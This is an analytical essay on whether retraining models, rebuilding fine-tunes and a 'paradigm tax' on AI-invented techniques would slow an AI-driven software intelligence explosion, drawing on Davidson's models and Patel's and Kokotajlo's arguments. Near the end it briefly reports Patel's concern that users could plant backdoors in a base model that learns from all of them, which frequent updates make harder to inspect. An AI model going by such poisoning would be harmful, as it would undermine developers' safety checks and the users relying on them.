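Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in a comment on Patel's December post that many copies of an AI can gather experience in parallel. He expects AIs to need perhaps 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a job, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it. At that rate, 10,000 copies would gather enough data in a tenth of the time a person needs. He makes an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

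Extra copies also can't shorten the wait for each result. Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. An AI that advises on annual contracts would have to wait a year for a customer's decision on whether to renew.

### Davidson's two-step model

Whether such delays affect the overall speed of AI progress depends on how often they recur. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson considers an extreme case in which developers must train every new model from scratch. A software intelligence explosion would begin when AI fully automates AI research. Better AI would then find better software, which would produce better AI, and progress would accelerate. Training a leading model takes about three months, so Davidson asks whether this retraining would stop the acceleration. He presents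 his answer as a rough research note.

AI has not yet fully automated AI research, but its share of the work is growing fast. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports on a paper by more than 20 researchers, including Hinton. According to the paper, AI did 1 per cent of research and development work with only light human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August.

Davidson measures software progress in doublings, where one doubling lets developers get the same ability from half as much computing. His central estimate is that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or above ten.

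With retraining, each cycle of progress has two steps: researchers improve the software, then train a new model with it. To halve the length of the cycle, they have to halve both steps. Suppose research takes 12 months and training takes three, for a total of 15. After five doublings of software efficiency that go into smarter models, research takes six months but training still takes three. The developer can use a further doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computing, which cuts training to 1.5 months and the whole cycle to 7.5, half its original length.

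Retraining raises the number of software doublings needed to double the pace of progress from five to six, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The extra doubling matters more if progress would otherwise have accelerated faster. If one software doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number to two.

The calculation assumes that one step finishes before the other starts. Research continues while a model trains, so this assumption probably overstates the delay. The calculation also assumes that the developer can spread training over enough chips to halve the time it takes. Davidson warns that retraining could slow progress much more if the developer can't do this.

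### Why the spreadsheet gives a longer delay

Davidson also built two simple spreadsheet models. Both start with an AI that can do all AI research and has just finished a 100-day training run. In the version without retraining, all the computing power used for that run goes into research, and every improvement takes effect at once. In the version with retraining, half goes into research and half into continued training.

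The table shows how many months each version takes until the AI's abilities become infinite, which is the end of the explosion in the model. In reality, progress would reach some limit before then.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
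| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. In both cases, researchers have half as much computing for research as they would without retraining. The slowdown is greater with the longer run because each day of new training adds a smaller fraction to the old. A day of training with half the computing adds 1/200 of the original amount after a 100-day run, compared with 1/60 after a 30-day run.

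Better algorithms gradually make each day of training more effective. In the 100-day version, a unit of training compute is four times as effective after 60 days as at the start. But total effective training has grown by only 60 per cent by then, because so much of it was done before the improvements. After 200 days, the total is 13 times its starting amount.

These delays are far longer than 20 per cent because the two analyses make different assumptions about the years before full automation. The two-step argument assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as software progress speeds up. The spreadsheet starts with software progress about ten times as fast as in early 2025, but with training runs still as long as they were then. That fits a sudden jump to automated research better than a gradual transition. Davidson concludes that with 100-day runs, an explosion in under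 10 months is unlikely without extreme assumptions.

### If fine-tunes need rebuilding too

Davidson's model covers the retraining of whole base models and does not include skills added to them separately. His version without retraining is meant for improvements that take effect immediately, such as better prompts and tool use, more efficient ways of running a model, "and perhaps also fine-tuning". He says these might allow very fast progress without training from scratch.

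This is a good approximation for fine-tuning as long as the base model stays the same. An adapter reaches every copy in seconds, and even Cursor's full cycle takes only hours. When the base model changes, the developer may have to rebuild the fine-tunes, a step that neither of Davidson's versions includes.

The effect depends on whether that step gets faster as the others do. Suppose rebuilding the fine-tunes adds one month to the 15-month cycle in the earlier example. If rebuilding them only takes training on stored data, the same efficiency gain that halves the base model's training time could also halve the rebuilding time, and six software doublings would still be enough to double the pace. If it depends on customers' reactions or on tests in the physical world, it might always take a month.

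| Software doublings | Cycle if rebuilding speeds up | Cycle if rebuilding always takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 months | 16 months |
| 6 | 8 months | 8.5 months |
| 12 | 4 months | 4.8 months |
| 18 | 2 months | 2.9 months |
| 30 | 0.5 months | 1.5 months |

At the start, the fixed month is one sixteenth of the cycle and has little effect on its length. After 30 doublings, it is about two thirds of the cycle, which can never become shorter than a month. A step that nothing speeds up can limit acceleration even if it starts as a small part of the cycle.

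However, this feedback loop would slow only if new models lost skills that AI research needs. A model that can no longer process insurance claims can still design its successor. Most AI research takes place on computers, where developers can store the tasks and check many of the results automatically, so these skills are among the easiest to rebuild. The delay from rebuilding skills is likely to matter more for how quickly AI takes over other work. Insurers that could keep using the old model would still have the skill in the meantime, but they would have to wait for the benefits of the new one.

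Frequent upgrades also leave less time to benefit from each round of learning. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in a reply to Patel's 2025 essay that AIs can make up for inefficient learning because a skill learned once can be deployed in many copies. This works best when the base model stays in use for a long time. If rebuilding a skill takes a month and a new base model arrives every six months, the newest model lacks the skill for a sixth of the time. If a new model arrives every month, the rebuilt skill is always one generation behind.

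### New techniques without a human literature

In his September 2026 article, Davidson adds a delay that applies even to knowledge every copy needs. Today's AIs learned about the Transformer from the original paper and from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that people wrote about it. If AIs invent something equally important, no such literature will exist. Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability the paradigm tax.

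His argument depends on which abilities AI has when it first matches human researchers. He expects it to be faster, more knowledgeable and far more numerous than they are, but to need many more examples to learn something new. Such an AI could be as good as people at using techniques it learned from human writing but worse at using techniques it invented.

Davidson thinks the obvious solution, adding the inventor's write-up of the new technique to the next model's training data, would help less than it seems, because a few papers can't replace a large body of varied examples. AIs could write those examples themselves, but this would take computing power, and synthetic text is often less effective for training than human text. Developers could also find ways for models to learn from fewer examples, or to learn more from what they read while working.

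Davidson doesn't expect the tax to stop progress from accelerating, because it would lengthen every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose three stages would have taken 12, six and three months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, nine and four and a half months, and each is still half as long as the one before. He also expects a slowdown once AI needs better training data than human experts can provide. He would be surprised if these problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

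The weak point is the assumption that the delay stays proportional. Writing millions of examples should get faster as AI improves, but an experiment that takes a fixed amount of time would limit the cycle's speed, as the fixed month does in the example above.

The paradigm tax differs from the work of rebuilding a fine-tune because developers can reuse the new literature. Once AIs have written many examples for a technique, every later base model can train on them, whatever its architecture. But a technique as important as the Transformer would probably also change the shape of the network. The first model to use it would then have little training data about its own design, and no old adapter would fit it.

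### Ways to shorten the delay

A developer can continue training existing weights instead of starting again. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same open checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kokotajlo describes more frequent updates in a comment on Patel's 2025 essay. In *AI 2027*, the developer adds a round of fine-tuning every week and later every day, with a growing share of data from real work. Each round starts from the previous weights, so the model does not have to relearn its earlier skills, although it can still forget them.

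This does not keep separate adapters working indefinitely. In Lin and colleagues' OLMo experiment, a weight change from an early checkpoint badly damaged a later one from the same training run. Staying with one line of weights also means giving up better architectures. A developer would eventually switch when a new architecture was worth more than the cost of rebuilding skills for it, and would then have to rebuild many at once.

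Stored experience makes such a switch easier, but a successor can't use all of it equally well. Jackson and colleagues try to train Composer only on conversations with the current version or a very recent one, because older data makes this kind of reinforcement learning harder. A new base model would therefore need new conversations as well. Until it had them, users would have to use a less practised model, unless the company kept the old one running.

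Skills written as text require no retraining and can pass between models from different companies. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that newer models use stored notes more successfully than older ones, which tended to mention them where they were irrelevant. In its example, Claude ignores a note about an apple when it doesn't matter, while Kimi K2.5 always finds a way to bring it up. Patel's objection that notes can't replace practice still applies to skills that are hard to put into words.

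An operator can combine these methods. On the day of an upgrade, the new model could start with the text skills while the old fine-tune kept handling the tasks where mistakes do the most harm. Meanwhile, the operator could distil the old fine-tune into the new model, and move those tasks over once the new model passed the tests.

### Reasons to expect longer delays

Companies may wait much longer to release a model than it takes to retrain one. Patel notes that Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 but did not release it until June, so anything the model learned inside the company in February took four months to reach outside users. Patel expects this delay to shrink if models start learning mainly from their users, because a company that waits would lose months of experience to its competitors.

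Shared learning could also make testing harder. Patel asks how a developer would stop users from planting backdoors in a base model that learns from all of them. If that model changed every day, a safety check before release would soon be out of date, so he suggests monthly or quarterly inspections. A developer that found a problem might have to hold back an update that also contained many useful skills.

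Some skills will not spread to every copy because their owners don't want them to. Davidson says that many companies' advantage over competitors comes from private data, and that AI providers currently attract business customers by promising never to train on it. He expects companies to agree to arrangements in which an AI trained on a firm's data works only for that firm. Such an AI could share its learning with the firm's other copies but not with the rest of the economy. Davidson acknowledges that this would be slower than pooling data from many firms.

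Separate weights also take more computing to run. A GPU works efficiently only when it processes many requests at once with the same weights, and Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400. A large company could supply that many, but an individual with a personal copy of the whole model might need over 100 times as much computing per request. Adapters largely avoid this problem because many users can share the base model, but each user's skill is then tied to that model.

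Learning may not grow in proportion to the number of copies. Patel expects the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next 1,000 much less, and he doubts that the millionth would see much that the others had missed. If he is right, a developer could rebuild most of a common skill from a small part of the old experience, but rare cases would take far longer to encounter again.
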